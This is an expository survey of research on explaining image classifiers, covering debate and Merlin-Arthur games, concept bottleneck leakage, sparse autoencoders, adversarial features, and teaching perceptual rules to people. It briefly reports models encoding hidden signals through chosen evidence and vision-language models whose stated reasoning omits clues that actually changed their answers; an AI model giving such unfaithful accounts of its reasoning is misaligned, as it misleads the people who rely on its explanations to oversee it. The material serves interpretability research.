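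The players were search programs that could try thousands of continuations against the judge before each move. The judge was a convolutional network that had already learned to recognise digits from four or six random pixels. The "random pixels" column below gives its accuracy at that task, and the other two columns give the share of games won by the honest player, averaged over which player goes first.

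| Pixels revealed | Random pixels, no debate | Debate, liar can change the claim | Debate, liar commits to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The comparison with random pixels is somewhat uneven, because the judge picks from ten digits without debate but compares only two in the last column. On the other hand, the researchers tried all nine lies for each image and counted the image as a loss if any lie succeeded. Most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. The rules let players reveal only non-black pixels, so the honest player could not refute these lies by revealing, for example, a black pixel where an 8 would have a stroke.

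Six pixels are less than 1% of the image, so a verdict can rest on very little evidence. But those pixels would be of little use to someone who had never seen digits. The judge had trained on 30,000 batches of 128 masked images before it judged debates from six pixels. The debate supplied the evidence, but the judge's ability to recognise digits came from that training.

Irving and colleagues also let people play an informal version with pictures of cats and dogs. Each player could talk freely but reveal only one pixel. An honest player might claim that the centre of a small rectangle is a cat's green eye. If the liar calls it a blade of grass, the honest player can point out that grass would continue above or below the rectangle. The argument narrows until the players disagree about a single pixel, which one of them can reveal. The researchers found lying extremely hard in this game but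 published no formal results.

The improvement over random pixels could come from informed players choosing the evidence, even without an opponent. A post on the forum LessWrong, *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2*, tested this by comparing debate with a single adviser who picks all the evidence. The judge saw 4 of an image's 36 cells. When the judge had trained only on random cells, a strong adviser learned to exploit its mistakes. Debate then led to the correct digit or category more often than the single adviser did, by 4.8 to 22.9 percentage points across six datasets.

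The advantage disappeared when the judge trained on evidence the players chose. On MNIST, when the judge could also see the first player's claim, it was right 94.4% of the time with a single adviser and at most 94.1% with a debate. It had learned to believe the claim most of the time, but it penalised lies often enough to keep the adviser honest. The post covers only small networks and simple images, so larger judges may benefit more from an opponent. But the results suggest that the opponent in the 2018 game helped mainly because the judge had not learned how to treat selected evidence.

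### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

A judge can also reach the right verdict from irrelevant evidence. Wäldchen and colleagues give the example of photographs of boats and islands that all show both sea and sky. A helper who selects one piece of each picture could show the classifier sea for every boat and sky for every island. A classifier trained together with this helper would learn the code and be right every time, even though neither sea nor sky distinguishes the two categories.

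A second, hostile helper prevents this. Merlin selects a few pixels to lead Arthur, the classifier, to the right category, and Morgana selects pixels to lead him to the wrong one. Arthur does not know who sent the pixels and may answer "don't know". If he accepts sky as proof of an island, Morgana can fool him with the sky from a boat picture. Arthur therefore has to stop accepting such pixels, and Merlin has to find ones that occur in only one of the categories.

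Completeness is the share of images that Arthur classifies correctly with Merlin's pixels, and soundness is the share on which Morgana fails to mislead him. Anyone can measure both on test images. Wäldchen and colleagues use them to bound the average precision of Merlin's selections, which is the probability that another image containing the same pixels belongs to the same category. If ε<sub>*c*</sub> and ε<sub>*s*</sub> are the failure rates for completeness and soundness in the worse of two equally common categories, then

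$$\text{precision}\ge 1-\varepsilon_c-\frac{(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}{1-\varepsilon_c+(\kappa/\alpha)\,\varepsilon_s}.$$

The number α compares Morgana's success at finding misleading pixels with Merlin's success at finding helpful ones. The number κ measures whether some features are spread over many images in one category but packed into a few in the other. Suppose the first category has six pictures, each showing a different fruit, and a seventh showing six different fish. The second has six pictures, each showing a different one of those fish, and a seventh showing all six fruits. Each fruit and fish occurs once in each category, so none of them is informative on its own. Yet Merlin can select a fruit to signal the first category and a fish to signal the second, and this code fails on only 2 of the 14 pictures. κ is 6 for these pictures.

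If the failure rates are 5% and κ and α are both 1, the guaranteed precision is 90%. If κ is 10 instead, the guarantee drops to about 60%, not much better than a coin toss. Wäldchen and colleagues cannot calculate κ for complex data, but they prove that it is at most the number of possible features in an image. For a small digit image, that number is about 2<sup>784</sup> if any set of pixels counts as a feature. The worst case is therefore still exponential, and the guarantee is useful only if κ is far smaller for real data. They conjecture that even where κ is large, Merlin would struggle to find the features that make it large.

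Their tests on pairs of digits fit this assumption. With moderate values of κ and α, the bound always stayed below the measured precision. It was close when Merlin could select many pixels, but far too low when he could select only a few. In one example, 13 images contained the pixels Merlin had selected from a 4, and all 13 were 4s.

Another test used census records instead of images. The researchers trained the system to accept only men and penalised Merlin for revealing a person's sex. Without Morgana's influence on training, the system continued to discriminate because Merlin used a code, sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. When the researchers required high soundness, Merlin either revealed the person's sex or, under a larger penalty, could no longer help Arthur, whose accuracy fell to 45%.

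Large photographs are harder to classify this way. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) report that the pixel version of the game classified only 35% of ImageNet photographs correctly, compared with 76% for an ordinary network. Accuracy rose to 67% when Merlin and Morgana instead chose 32 concepts from a vocabulary, after CLIP had scored each photograph for the presence of each concept. Morgana misled Arthur on fewer than 0.1% of the test photographs. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories, the concept version classified 83% correctly, slightly more than the ordinary network.

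These results do not show how informative the selected concepts are. Turan and colleagues note that κ and α cannot in general be estimated from data, and treat the theorem as motivation instead of calculating its bound. Measuring precision directly would require the same selection to recur in many photographs, which rarely happens with CLIP's continuous scores. The game also tests only the step from concepts to verdict. If CLIP gives a high score to "snow" for a photograph that contains none, Merlin can pass that score to Arthur as evidence.

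## Explaining verdicts through concepts and internal features

If a network reaches a verdict in a moderate number of small steps, an explanation could list the results of those steps instead of pixels, as in "It has pointed ears, a thick coat and a curled tail, so it is a husky." Danhofer and colleagues proved that such steps exist for anything a computer can calculate efficiently, but their proof doesn't guarantee that people have names for the results. Some researchers therefore make networks use concepts that people have chosen, while others look inside trained networks and try to name what they find.

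### A bottleneck of 112 bird attributes

A concept bottleneck model first predicts concepts named by people and then reaches its verdict from those alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, built one for CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. A convolutional network gives each photograph 112 scores for attributes such as wing colour and beak shape. The model then calculates a weighted sum of these scores for each species and picks the species with the highest total. A user can see which attributes counted most, correct a score that looks wrong, and check whether the verdict changes.

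Koh and colleagues trained the two parts in three ways. In the independent version, the second part learns from the true attributes. In the sequential version, it learns from the scores that the finished first part produces. In the joint version, both parts learn together, and training minimises

$$\text{species loss}+\lambda\times\text{attribute loss},$$

where λ sets how much the attributes matter. For the birds, λ was only 0.01.

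| Model | Wrong species | Wrong attributes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 17.5% | 9.3%, when read from its internal activity |
| Joint bottleneck | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Independent bottleneck | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential bottleneck | 24.3% | 3.4% |

The joint version was only 2.4 percentage points less accurate than the ordinary network. The bottleneck models also made fewer errors when the background was misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted each species onto its own type of scenery for training, then reassigned the scenery for testing. The ordinary network got 63% of these test pictures wrong, while the bottleneck models got 48% to 50% wrong. An attribute such as a red wing occurs in several species and therefore appears against several backgrounds, so the background is a poorer clue to the attribute than to the species.

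In a second task, grading arthritis in knee X-rays from 0 to 3, replacing two of the ten predicted concepts with a radiologist's ratings cut the typical error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. However, when λ was too small, replacing the joint model's scores with the true ratings made its grades slightly worse. The model's second part had evidently learned to use the scores for something other than the concepts they were named after.

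### Leakage

Researchers call this extra information leakage. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) describes an example from X-ray models trained on one concept at a time. For one of the ten concepts, a model given the radiologist's true rating had a typical error of 0.80. A jointly trained model given only its own score for that concept had an error of 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 it reached with all ten. An estimate of a rating should not be more useful than the rating itself, so the score must have carried other information about the knee. With sequential training the error was 0.75, which suggests that most of the leakage came from training the two parts together.

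Separate training does not always prevent it. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network to give two scores to handwritten digits, one for "is a 4" and one for "is a 5". Neither the training data nor the test data contained any 4s or 5s, so the true answer to both questions was always no. A second network had to decide from the two scores alone whether each digit was odd or even. It should have done no better than chance, but it was right 69% of the time.

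The scores were probabilities, which depend on how far an image lies from the boundary between "4" and "not a 4". An open-topped 9 might score 0.02 and a 1 might score 0.0001. Both scores mean "no", but the second network can use the difference between them as information about the digit's shape.

Rounding every score to yes or no is only a partial remedy, because some of the information remains. Eight yes-or-no answers have 256 possible combinations, enough to give each of 200 bird species its own code, and the bird model has 112. Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes-or-no concepts, chosen at random, captured a good deal of information about the digits.

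*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) gives a formal definition. If *C* is the true value of a concept, *Ĉ* the model's score for it and *Y* the final label, there is task leakage when

$$I(\hat C;Y)>I(C;Y).$$

Here *I* is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025) uses this idea to define two scores, one for information about the label and one for information about other concepts.

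A model's concepts can have a low leakage score without being a good explanation. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports the first score for four designs, each trained once. A plain concept bottleneck scored 0.052, two designs that are more flexible scored about 0.10, and the fourth, ECBM, scored 0.002. But ECBM predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts. Its concepts leak little because the verdict doesn't depend on them.

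### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

Another problem is that the bird attributes were assigned by species instead of by photograph. One paid worker had marked the attributes in each photograph, with many mistakes, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If most crow photographs were marked as showing black wings, every crow photograph got that label, even if the wings were out of sight.

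Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB*, point out that a model can get all these attributes right without detecting any of them, by recognising the species and looking up its list. The attributes would then follow from the verdict instead of explaining it. The voted labels agree with the workers' original marks on only about 82% of photograph-and-attribute pairs, so a model that is right about 97% of the voted labels must be predicting many attributes from the species' general appearance.

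Saralajew and colleagues also trained classifiers on the original marks alone, without the photographs. The best classifier identified the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 73% for a jointly trained bottleneck model that sees the photographs. The marks contain errors and leave out fine differences, so 37.5% is not a strict upper limit for a model that relies only on the concepts. But the gap is large enough to make it unclear where the rest of the bottleneck model's accuracy comes from.

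To find out, the group limited how much of the photograph could affect each attribute score. They then fitted a simple classifier to the resulting scores to measure how much information the scores contained about the species.

| Area that can affect one score | Attributes right | Species right, from the scores alone |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the photograph | 95.8% | 72% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 43% |
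| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 16% |

Attribute accuracy falls by five points from the first row to the second, while species accuracy falls by 29. Most of the species information in the scores therefore depended on evidence from outside a small patch. The comparison is imperfect because the networks also differ in other ways, and very small patches cut off shapes and patterns that belong to an attribute.

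Even when a score depends on a small patch, that patch may be on the wrong part of the bird. With the voted labels, the patch used to score a head attribute was close to the head 80% of the time, but the patch used to score a body attribute was close to the body only 18% of the time. The model often used the head as evidence for wings and tails, since the head is a good clue to the species and the species determines all the labels. Training on the original marks changed the figures to 59% for head attributes and 46% for body attributes.

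In the most direct test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the part of the bird relevant to a concept. They used a concept embedding model, a popular design that shows the user a single score for each concept but passes a whole list of numbers for each one to its second part. Blurring the relevant part lowered the concept's score by an average of 0.034 on a scale from 0 to 1, and blurring a random area lowered it by half as much. Yet blurring the relevant part changed the predicted species in 19% of cases, while a user watching the scores would have seen almost no change.

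Some leakage may be worth accepting. Saralajew and colleagues agree that a model may need extra information when its list of concepts is incomplete, as the bird list is. An experienced birdwatcher may recognise a species by an overall look that the 112 attributes miss. A model that uses such information can still be useful, but its verdict should not be presented as following from the attributes alone.

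### Descriptions written by a language model

Concept bottlenecks need people to label concepts in thousands of pictures. Menon and Vondrick (2022), in *Visual Classification via Description from Large Language Models*, avoided this by asking the language model GPT-3 which visual features distinguish each category. For a hen, it might list a beak and feathers. CLIP, which can measure how well a text matches a photograph, then supplied the scores. If *D*(*c*) is the set of descriptors for category *c* and φ(*d*, *x*) measures how well descriptor *d* matches photograph *x*, the category's score is the average

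$$s(c,x)=\frac{1}{|D(c)|}\sum_{d\in D(c)}\phi(d,x).$$

The program picks the category with the highest score. With the smallest version of CLIP that Menon and Vondrick tried, accuracy on ImageNet rose from 58.5% with category names alone to 63.0%. They called the model "explainable by construction", because anyone can see which descriptors scored highly.

GPT-3 made some odd mistakes, such as giving jackfruit descriptors for taste and smell, and describing the category "Vespa", which contains scooters, as a wasp because the word means "wasp" in Italian. Errors like these are easy to find and correct because the descriptors are in plain language. It is harder to tell whether the sensible descriptors did what they seemed to do.

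Roth, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Waffling around for Performance*. They took the original method's texts, such as "waffle, which has a round shape", and replaced the descriptor after the category name with random words or strings of characters.

| Text compared with the photograph | Average accuracy on eight collections |
|---|---|
| Category name only | 57.3% |
| Name with GPT-3's descriptors | 58.6% |
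| Name with the same random choice of GPT-3's descriptors for every category | 58.2% |
| Name with random words and characters | 58.6% |

The likely reason is averaging. CLIP's score for a text depends partly on accidents of wording, which tend to cancel out over many versions of a text that all contain the word "waffle". Roth and colleagues also tried using only the best-matching descriptor for each category. This should have raised accuracy if the match reflected something real in the photograph, but accuracy fell.

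Most of the original gain on ImageNet came from comparing the descriptors with a weak baseline. Roth and colleagues put "A photo of a" before each category name, as CLIP's developers had suggested, and this raised the accuracy without descriptors to 62.0%. The descriptors' advantage shrank from 4.5 percentage points to 1.1.

Adding the descriptors to the random words and a general hint such as "food" still raised the average from 59.5% to 60.2%. Descriptors help much more when CLIP has not learned the name. Menon and Vondrick searched for pictures of the word game Wordle and of the *Ever Given*, the ship that blocked the Suez Canal in 2021, both of which became famous after CLIP's training. Searching with descriptors turned up the right pictures, while searching by name turned up only one of the ship and none of the game. Rewriting the descriptors for "wedding" to include a kimono or a dashiki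 as well as a tuxedo also made the program better at recognising weddings from other cultures.

So descriptors can affect a verdict through their meaning, but higher accuracy does not show that they did. The list of scores accurately records the numbers the program averaged, but it is weaker evidence about what was in the picture, because each text also contains the category name. "Hen, which has a beak" may score highly because the photograph looks like a hen, even if the beak is hidden. To test whether a visible beak mattered, one could hide it in the photograph and check whether this descriptor's score falls more than the scores of nonsense descriptors.

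### Curve detectors and a hand-written copy

Researchers can study what a network has learned instead of giving it concepts in advance. From 2020 to 2021, Nick Cammarata and colleagues did this for a small group of neurons in InceptionV1, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. A neuron here is one learned filter and the map of values it produces. Ten neurons in a middle layer each respond strongly to curves facing a particular direction.

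*Curve Detectors*, the group's first article on these neurons, explains why they make a good test case. Researchers already agree that the first layer of such networks often contains edge detectors, and curves are only a little more complex than edges. Curves are also easy to draw by computer, so the group could vary a curve's angle and radius and measure each neuron's response.

The group then traced how the network builds these responses over five layers. The first layers detect edges at different angles, later ones detect lines, and the layer before the curve detectors responds to short or rough curves. A curve detector adds up fragments that lie along the curve it detects and subtracts fragments that bend the other way. Detectors for different directions use rotated versions of the same weight pattern.

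In *Curve Circuits* (2021), the group tested this account by rebuilding the detectors. One member wrote a short Python program that set the weights of several hundred artificial neurons across the five layers without copying the network's weights. The group then showed both versions drawn curves with a range of radii and directions, and the artificial neurons responded much like the originals.

This is unusually strong evidence for an explanation, because people had to understand the steps well enough to write them down. Training had found a rule that a person could then write as a short program, which engineers had hoped for decades to do directly. But the copy was less robust than the original to colours and textures. Its agreement with the original on drawn curves also does not show how well InceptionV1 would classify real photographs with the hand-written part in place. The artificial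 neurons reproduce the main idea of the detectors but leave out details that may matter for fur or feathers.

The rebuilt part is also tiny. The ten curve detectors are in a layer of 480 neurons, and InceptionV1 has many more layers above it. Curves also have a geometric definition that people knew before they looked inside the network, whereas nobody could write down in advance what a neuron for "husky-like face" should respond to. The group acknowledges in its first article that not every neuron has a single meaning. Many respond to several unrelated things, such as cats' faces and the fronts of cars.

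### A dictionary of 32,000 features

Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to deal with these mixed neurons. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite another model's internal activity as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. If *a* is the list of numbers that the model computes for one part of an image, the autoencoder looks for an approximation

$$a\approx z_1d_1+z_2d_2+\cdots+z_cd_c,$$

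where each *d<sub>i</sub>* is a dictionary entry and almost all of the amounts *z<sub>i</sub>* are zero. The hope is that each entry stands for one thing even when each neuron stands for several. When researchers applied this method to InceptionV1's early layers, they found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the ten known ones, and split some mixed neurons into parts with clearer meanings.

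Fel, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Into the Rabbit Hull*, built a much larger dictionary for a version of Meta's vision network DINOv2 that describes a photograph with 261 lists of 768 numbers. Most of the lists correspond to one small square of the picture each. The dictionary has 32,000 entries, about 42 for every number in a list. The autoencoder may use about eight entries to rewrite each list, and it reproduces more than 88% of the variation in the network's activity.

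If the final classifier is linear, its score for "husky" is a weighted sum of the network's numbers, with weights *w*. The score can then be split exactly into contributions from the entries and a remainder *r* from the activity that the dictionary misses:

$$\text{score}=\sum_i z_i\,(d_i\cdot w)+r\cdot w.$$

Composition makes this kind of moderate-sized account possible. But eight entries for each of 261 lists come to about 2,000 contributions per photograph. A person could read the ten largest, but would have to check for each photograph whether those ten determine the verdict. When husky and wolf are nearly tied, even a small *r* could decide between them.

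The entries also need names. *ConceptScope* (2025) describes the usual way to find one, which is to collect the images that activate an entry most strongly and look for what they have in common. Suppose the top hundred images for an entry all show pointed ears. Someone might call it "pointed ear", but weaker responses can easily outnumber the strong ones, and many of the weaker ones might come from rooftops or folded paper. A fair test of the name is to use it to predict which new images will activate the entry, including images of pointed ears, which should activate it, and images of rooftops, which should not.

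Mateusz Pach and colleagues made a related measurement on CLIP in 2025. They scored each neuron and each dictionary entry by how similar the images that activated it were to one another, and checked these scores against people's judgments. The dictionary entries scored clearly higher than the original neurons. This shows that an entry tends to activate on similar-looking images, but people may still struggle to describe what the images share.

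Some of DINOv2's features are easy to misname by looking only at where they appear. Fel and colleagues found that image classification draws on what they call "Elsewhere" concepts, which are active everywhere in a picture except on a particular object, but only if the object is present. In a picture of a rabbit on grass, such a concept would be active on the grass but depend on the rabbit. A user would probably name it "grass" and conclude that the network was relying on the background. The concept could be described as "not the rabbit, in a picture that contains a rabbit", but few people would think of that as a visual feature.

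The dictionary itself depends on the researchers' choices. Fel and colleagues note that ordinary sparse autoencoders can produce different entries from one training run to the next on the same network. They reduced this problem by requiring every entry to be a mixture of activity patterns from real images. *Archetypal SAE* (2025) describes an earlier dictionary of this type with 16,000 entries, including one group for animals' ears, eyebrows and cheeks and another for the area under an object. A more stable dictionary is easier to study and check, but stability alone does not prove that the network computes with those entries.

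Fel and colleagues also found signs that a sum of a few separate features does not fully describe how the network represents an image. Many entries were more alike than the theory behind sparse autoencoders predicts, and the activity within one image varied smoothly in a few directions. They hypothesize that the network instead places each part of an image between typical examples. A patch might be close to "rabbit" among animals, "brown" among colours and "fluffy" among textures. If this is right, an explanation should report positions between examples rather than list features as present or absent.

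A dictionary of 32,000 entries is far more detailed than the few dozen dimensions needed to summarise how people judge the similarity of everyday objects. Some of the difference arises because many entries describe small details, such as edges, positions or lighting. But the size of the difference also makes it unlikely that every entry has an existing name.

### Features that people cannot see

A network can also rely on patterns that predict the category well but mean nothing to people. Changes to the pixels too small for a person to see can make a network call a dog a cat. In a 2019 paper, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues argued that these changes alter real features of the data that people do not notice. Many researchers had regarded the errors as a defect of training.

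Let *y* be +1 for one category and −1 for the other, and let *f*(*x*) be a feature of image *x*. The feature is useful if the average of *y f*(*x*) is positive, which means that it tends to have the right sign. It is robustly useful if the average of

$$\min_{\delta}\; y\,f(x+\delta)$$

is still positive, where δ can be any change small enough to be allowed. A non-robust feature is useful, but small changes can reverse it.

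High input dimension makes such features easy to construct. Suppose a feature adds up the brightness of 784 pixels, each on a scale from 0 to 1 and weighted by +1 or −1, and averages +5 in one category and −5 in the other. Changing every pixel by 0.02, about five of the 255 steps in a typical image file, can move the sum by 784 × 0.02 = 15.7. This is enough to reverse its sign, although the picture looks the same.

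To show that networks learn features like this, Ilyas and colleagues slightly altered photographs from CIFAR-10 so that a trained network put them in a different category, and then relabelled them with that category. A picture that still looked like a dog to a person might now have the label "cat". They trained a new network only on these pictures and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels. When they had chosen the new categories at random, the new network was right 63% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

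In 2019, Gabriel Goh found some evidence that traces of visible features had slipped into the altered pictures in the version with random categories. But the researchers had also run a stricter version, in which each category always changed to the next one on the list. A network that learned visible features from those pictures would give the wrong answer for every ordinary photograph. The new network was still right 44% of the time, so the invisible patterns must carry real information about the categories.

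If a network relies on such patterns, the explanation "pointed ears and a thick coat" can be true of the picture and still leave out much of what produced the verdict. A faithful explanation would also have to include those patterns, but concept names cannot describe them because they have no appearance that people recognise.

People can influence which features a network uses. Training it on correctly labeled images that have been slightly altered to mislead it as much as possible discourages features that small changes can reverse. Gradient maps of networks trained this way tend to look more like the objects in the picture, but the networks usually lose some accuracy on ordinary photographs. The gap between a network's features and human ones therefore depends partly on how people train it.

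### Reasons in words

Vision-language models, which take in both images and text, can give reasons without any dictionary or list of attributes. If a user asks one why a photograph shows a husky, it may mention pale eyes, a mask-like pattern on the face and a curled tail. This may describe the dog correctly, but the model generates the answer in the same way as any other text, and training on text about huskies would make those words likely even if the verdict had depended on the sledge behind the dog.

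In a 2025 conference paper, Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank compared what influenced a model's answer with what influenced its explanation. They hid parts of the image and the question to estimate how much each part contributed to the answer and to the explanation. If the explanation reflects the basis of the answer, the two sets of contributions should be similar. They were less similar in vision-language models than in text-only models. The image also contributed more to the explanations than to the answers, so an explanation could be full of visual detail even when the answer had depended mainly on the wording of the question. The estimates come from a method related to SHAP, which has its own limits, so the comparison is better evidence of a general mismatch than of what decided any one answer.

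Another way to test an explanation is to add a clue to the input that should not affect the answer, check whether it does, and then see whether the model's stated reasoning mentions it. Sriram Balasubramanian and colleagues did this for vision-language models in 2025, with clues in the text and in the images. Image clues matter most for a perceptual verdict, but the models' stated reasoning rarely included subtle ones, even when they had influenced the answers. It included explicit text clues more often. Models trained to reason at length before answering had the same weakness.

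A model's report of what it sees may also come from what it has learned about the category. For the 2025 study *Vision Language Models are Biased*, An Vo and colleagues altered familiar images, for example by adding a fourth stripe to the Adidas logo or a fifth leg to a dog, and asked five leading models from that spring to count the altered features. The models were right only 17% of the time on average, and often gave the usual number. Newer models may count better, and a counting error is not in itself an unfaithful explanation. But if a model reports four legs because dogs have four legs, the verdict "dog" led to the report, rather than the other way round. The same reversal happens when a model recognises a bird's species and then fills in its attributes.

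A user can spot some unfaithful explanations by reading them, without access to the network. Balasubramanian and colleagues found that many models sometimes reasoned correctly towards one answer and then abruptly gave another, which suggested that a planted clue had changed the answer. When the reasoning leads smoothly to the answer, the user has to change the picture to learn more, for instance by covering the sledge and asking again.

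## Whether a stated rule can pass on a perceptual skill

Covering part of a picture and running the model again tests whether an explanation matches the model. A stricter test is to give the explanation to someone who lacks the skill and measure how well they then perform. "It just looks like a husky" may be sincere, but it wouldn't improve a beginner's score. Passing this test shows that people can use the rule, but it doesn't prove that the explanation is faithful to the model, because a rule can teach people a category even if the network relies on something else.

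### One minute of instruction on day-old chicks

Egg producers want to remove male chicks soon after hatching, because males eat feed and never lay. Biederman and Shiffrar (1987) explain in *Sexing Day-Old Chicks* that visible signs such as the rooster's comb appear only after a month, and that nobody had a reliable way to sort newly hatched chicks by eye until Japanese specialists found one in the late 1920s. The sexer opens the chick's vent and looks at the bead, a swelling about the size of a pinhead. Professionals sort around 1,000 chicks an hour with over 98% accuracy, looking at each bead for about half a second.

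The skill soon gained a reputation as mysterious. An early article in Canadian Poultry Magazine describes letters from readers who had heard that only a few Japanese people with "an extra sense" could learn it. In *The art of chicken sexing*, Horsey (2002) quotes a professional who said of one chick, "There was nothing there but I knew it was a cockerel."

Biederman and Shiffrar's expert, Heimer Carlson, had sexed 55 million chicks in 50 years. They watched him work and asked him to circle the important region in each of 18 published pictures. They then worked out for themselves that, in the region he circled, the bead bulges outwards in males and is flat or hollow in females. Carlson agreed when they showed him sketches of the difference.

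They turned this into an instruction sheet that took about a minute to read. The instructions were to find two large lobes near the bottom of the picture and look at the swelling between or just above their ends. A round swelling, like a ball or a watermelon, meant male, and a flat or pointed one meant female. University students and staff with no experience with chicks sorted the 18 pictures before and after reading the sheet. Five professionals, each with at least 18 years' experience, sorted the same pictures.

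| Group | Correct, all pictures counted equally | Correct, weighted by how common each type is |
|---|---|---|
| Novices before the sheet | 60.5% | 65.3% |
| Novices after the sheet | 84% | 89.8% |
| Professionals | 72% | 84.1% |

Another 16 novices took the test twice without the sheet, and their average fell from 59% to 54%, so a second attempt alone does not explain the gain. The instructed novices also began to make the same mistakes as the professionals. The correlation between the two groups' scores on individual pictures rose from 0.21 to 0.82.

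But the novices had not become better sexers than the professionals. The pictures came from articles meant to illustrate rare and difficult types. With a live chick, a sexer can press on the bead and watch its shape change, and most of the professionals had reservations about working from pictures. In one picture of a female, the camera angle made a hollow bead look round, and all five professionals got it wrong. The novices did not have to handle a chick or decide in half a second. Biederman and Shiffrar also tested their rule on the same 18 pictures they had studied to find it. New pictures would have made a better test, but the rule is probably not an accident of those 18, because some sexers already described males as "round" and females as "pointy".

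The professionals estimated that they needed only 2.4 months, on average, to reach 95% accuracy. Reaching their best took two to six years, mostly because they had to learn rare "types". One sexer counted 45 types for each sex, and another had heard of more than 1,000. They had a financial reason to learn the rare types. One hatchery in the 1960s paid one cent for each correct chick and charged 35 cents for each mistake, so a sexer with 98% accuracy earned 28 cents per 100 chicks and one with 99% accuracy earned 64. The full skill therefore seems to combine a short rule for most chicks with remembered examples for the rest. Biederman and Shiffrar suggest that an album of rare types, with the critical features marked, could help people learn those examples faster.

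Horsey argues that quick judgements like these depend on separate cues even when people experience them as a single impression. His main evidence comes from reading. Adults feel that they recognise whole words, but when experimenters asked whether a word named a flower, people often accepted "rows", evidently because they had converted the letters into the sound of "rose" without noticing. It is therefore plausible that people who sex chicks also use cues they don't notice. But people designed alphabets as small sets of separate signs, so reading may be easier to break down into cues than recognising an animal.

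### Noticing a cue without knowing that it matters

Biederman had studied the published pictures on and off for almost 20 years without finding the difference that novices later learned in a minute. *Difficulty in Learning to Read Speech Spectrograms* (Gabrys, 1990) investigated why such simple cues can be so hard to discover.

Ten students spent up to four one-hour sessions learning to name the sounds in artificial spectrograms, and a computer showed them the correct answer after every mistake. The patterns for /b/ and /p/ differed in several ways, while those for /t/ and /k/ differed only in the number of dark areas. Those for /d/ and /g/ were identical, but next to a /g/, two of the vowel's dark bands curved towards each other. Nine students learned to tell /b/ from /p/, six learned to tell /t/ from /k/, and only two learned to tell /d/ from /g/. Eight of the ten had mentioned whether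 the bands were curved or straight, so they could see the cue, but most of them did not connect it with the consonant.

Gabrys suspected that people search for cues inside the shape they are trying to name and neglect the shapes next to it. A second experiment, with 48 other students, only partly supported this. Each answer now depended on two features, which were either in the same shape or in neighbouring ones. Students learned to use the curved bands, which were easy to notice, just as quickly in both cases. They took longer to learn to use the less noticeable dark areas when the features were in neighbouring shapes, needing until at least the 15th block of eight examples instead of about the 10th. The first experiment may have been harder because students also had to name the vowel, and several had tried to use the curved bands for that.

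Gabrys never told the students the rules, so these experiments show why people miss a cue but not how much it helps to point it out. Victor Zue's teaching is better evidence of that. Gabrys reports that Zue used his own rules to teach others to read spectrograms in about 40 hours, compared with the 2,000 he had needed himself. In the 1940s, Ralph Potter and colleagues had also taught people to identify important features in spectrograms, but the learners picked up only about four new words an hour, however many they already knew. Zue's rules may have carried over to new words better because they covered how neighbouring sounds change one another.

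### Sex from photographs of the retina

Carlson and Zue already had the skills that researchers wanted to explain. In 2018 Ryan Poplin and colleagues at Google reported that they had trained a network in a skill that no person had. It could predict a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye. Its AUC, a common measure of accuracy, was 0.97. This means that if we pick one man's eye and one woman's at random, there is a 97% chance that the network gives the man's eye the higher score for "male", compared with 50% for guessing.

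Eye specialists could not say what the network had found. Their suggestions ranged from the layout of the blood vessels to traces of mascara. In *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (2020), Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues tested several ideas on their own network, which was right 82.9% of the time. One was that women's retinas show a pattern because each cell randomly switches off one of its two X chromosomes. If so, the network should have had trouble with women who have only one X chromosome (Turner syndrome). But it classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the condition as female, so the team rejected the idea.

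They then covered small parts of photographs with grey squares and recorded how the network's score changed. The area around the optic disc, where the nerve and the main blood vessels meet the retina, mattered in 80% of 120 photographs. The centre of the macula, the region for sharp vision, mattered in about half. They could see no difference between men's and women's maculae, and the sizes and positions of the macula's centre and the disc, measured in 15,000 photographs, overlapped heavily between the sexes. But after looking through hundreds of photographs, they noticed that certain blood vessels tend to leave the disc at a wider angle in men.

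Dieck and colleagues tested this rule in an online quiz. Participants read a tutorial, practised on 50 photographs with feedback, and then judged 50 more without feedback. The 210 participants averaged 54% correct. The difference from guessing was statistically significant, but too small to be of much use in judging a single eye. Ophthalmologists did no better than anyone else, and the best participants reached about 70%. Dieck and colleagues concluded that the network must be using further features, some perhaps "unconceivable to us".

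Combining several measurements works better than relying on one angle. Takehiro Yamashita and colleagues measured the shape of the disc, the paths and angles of blood vessels, and the colour around the disc, and combined them in a formula. Dieck and colleagues give the formula's AUC as 0.78. The formula adds up many weak clues with fitted weights, which people would find hard to do by eye.

In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method* (2023), Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues used a more careful procedure to find teachable differences. They trained a network on retinal photographs and studied maps of the areas that affected its predictions. They also used a program to alter photographs until the network scored them as more male or more female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a more prominent optic disc.

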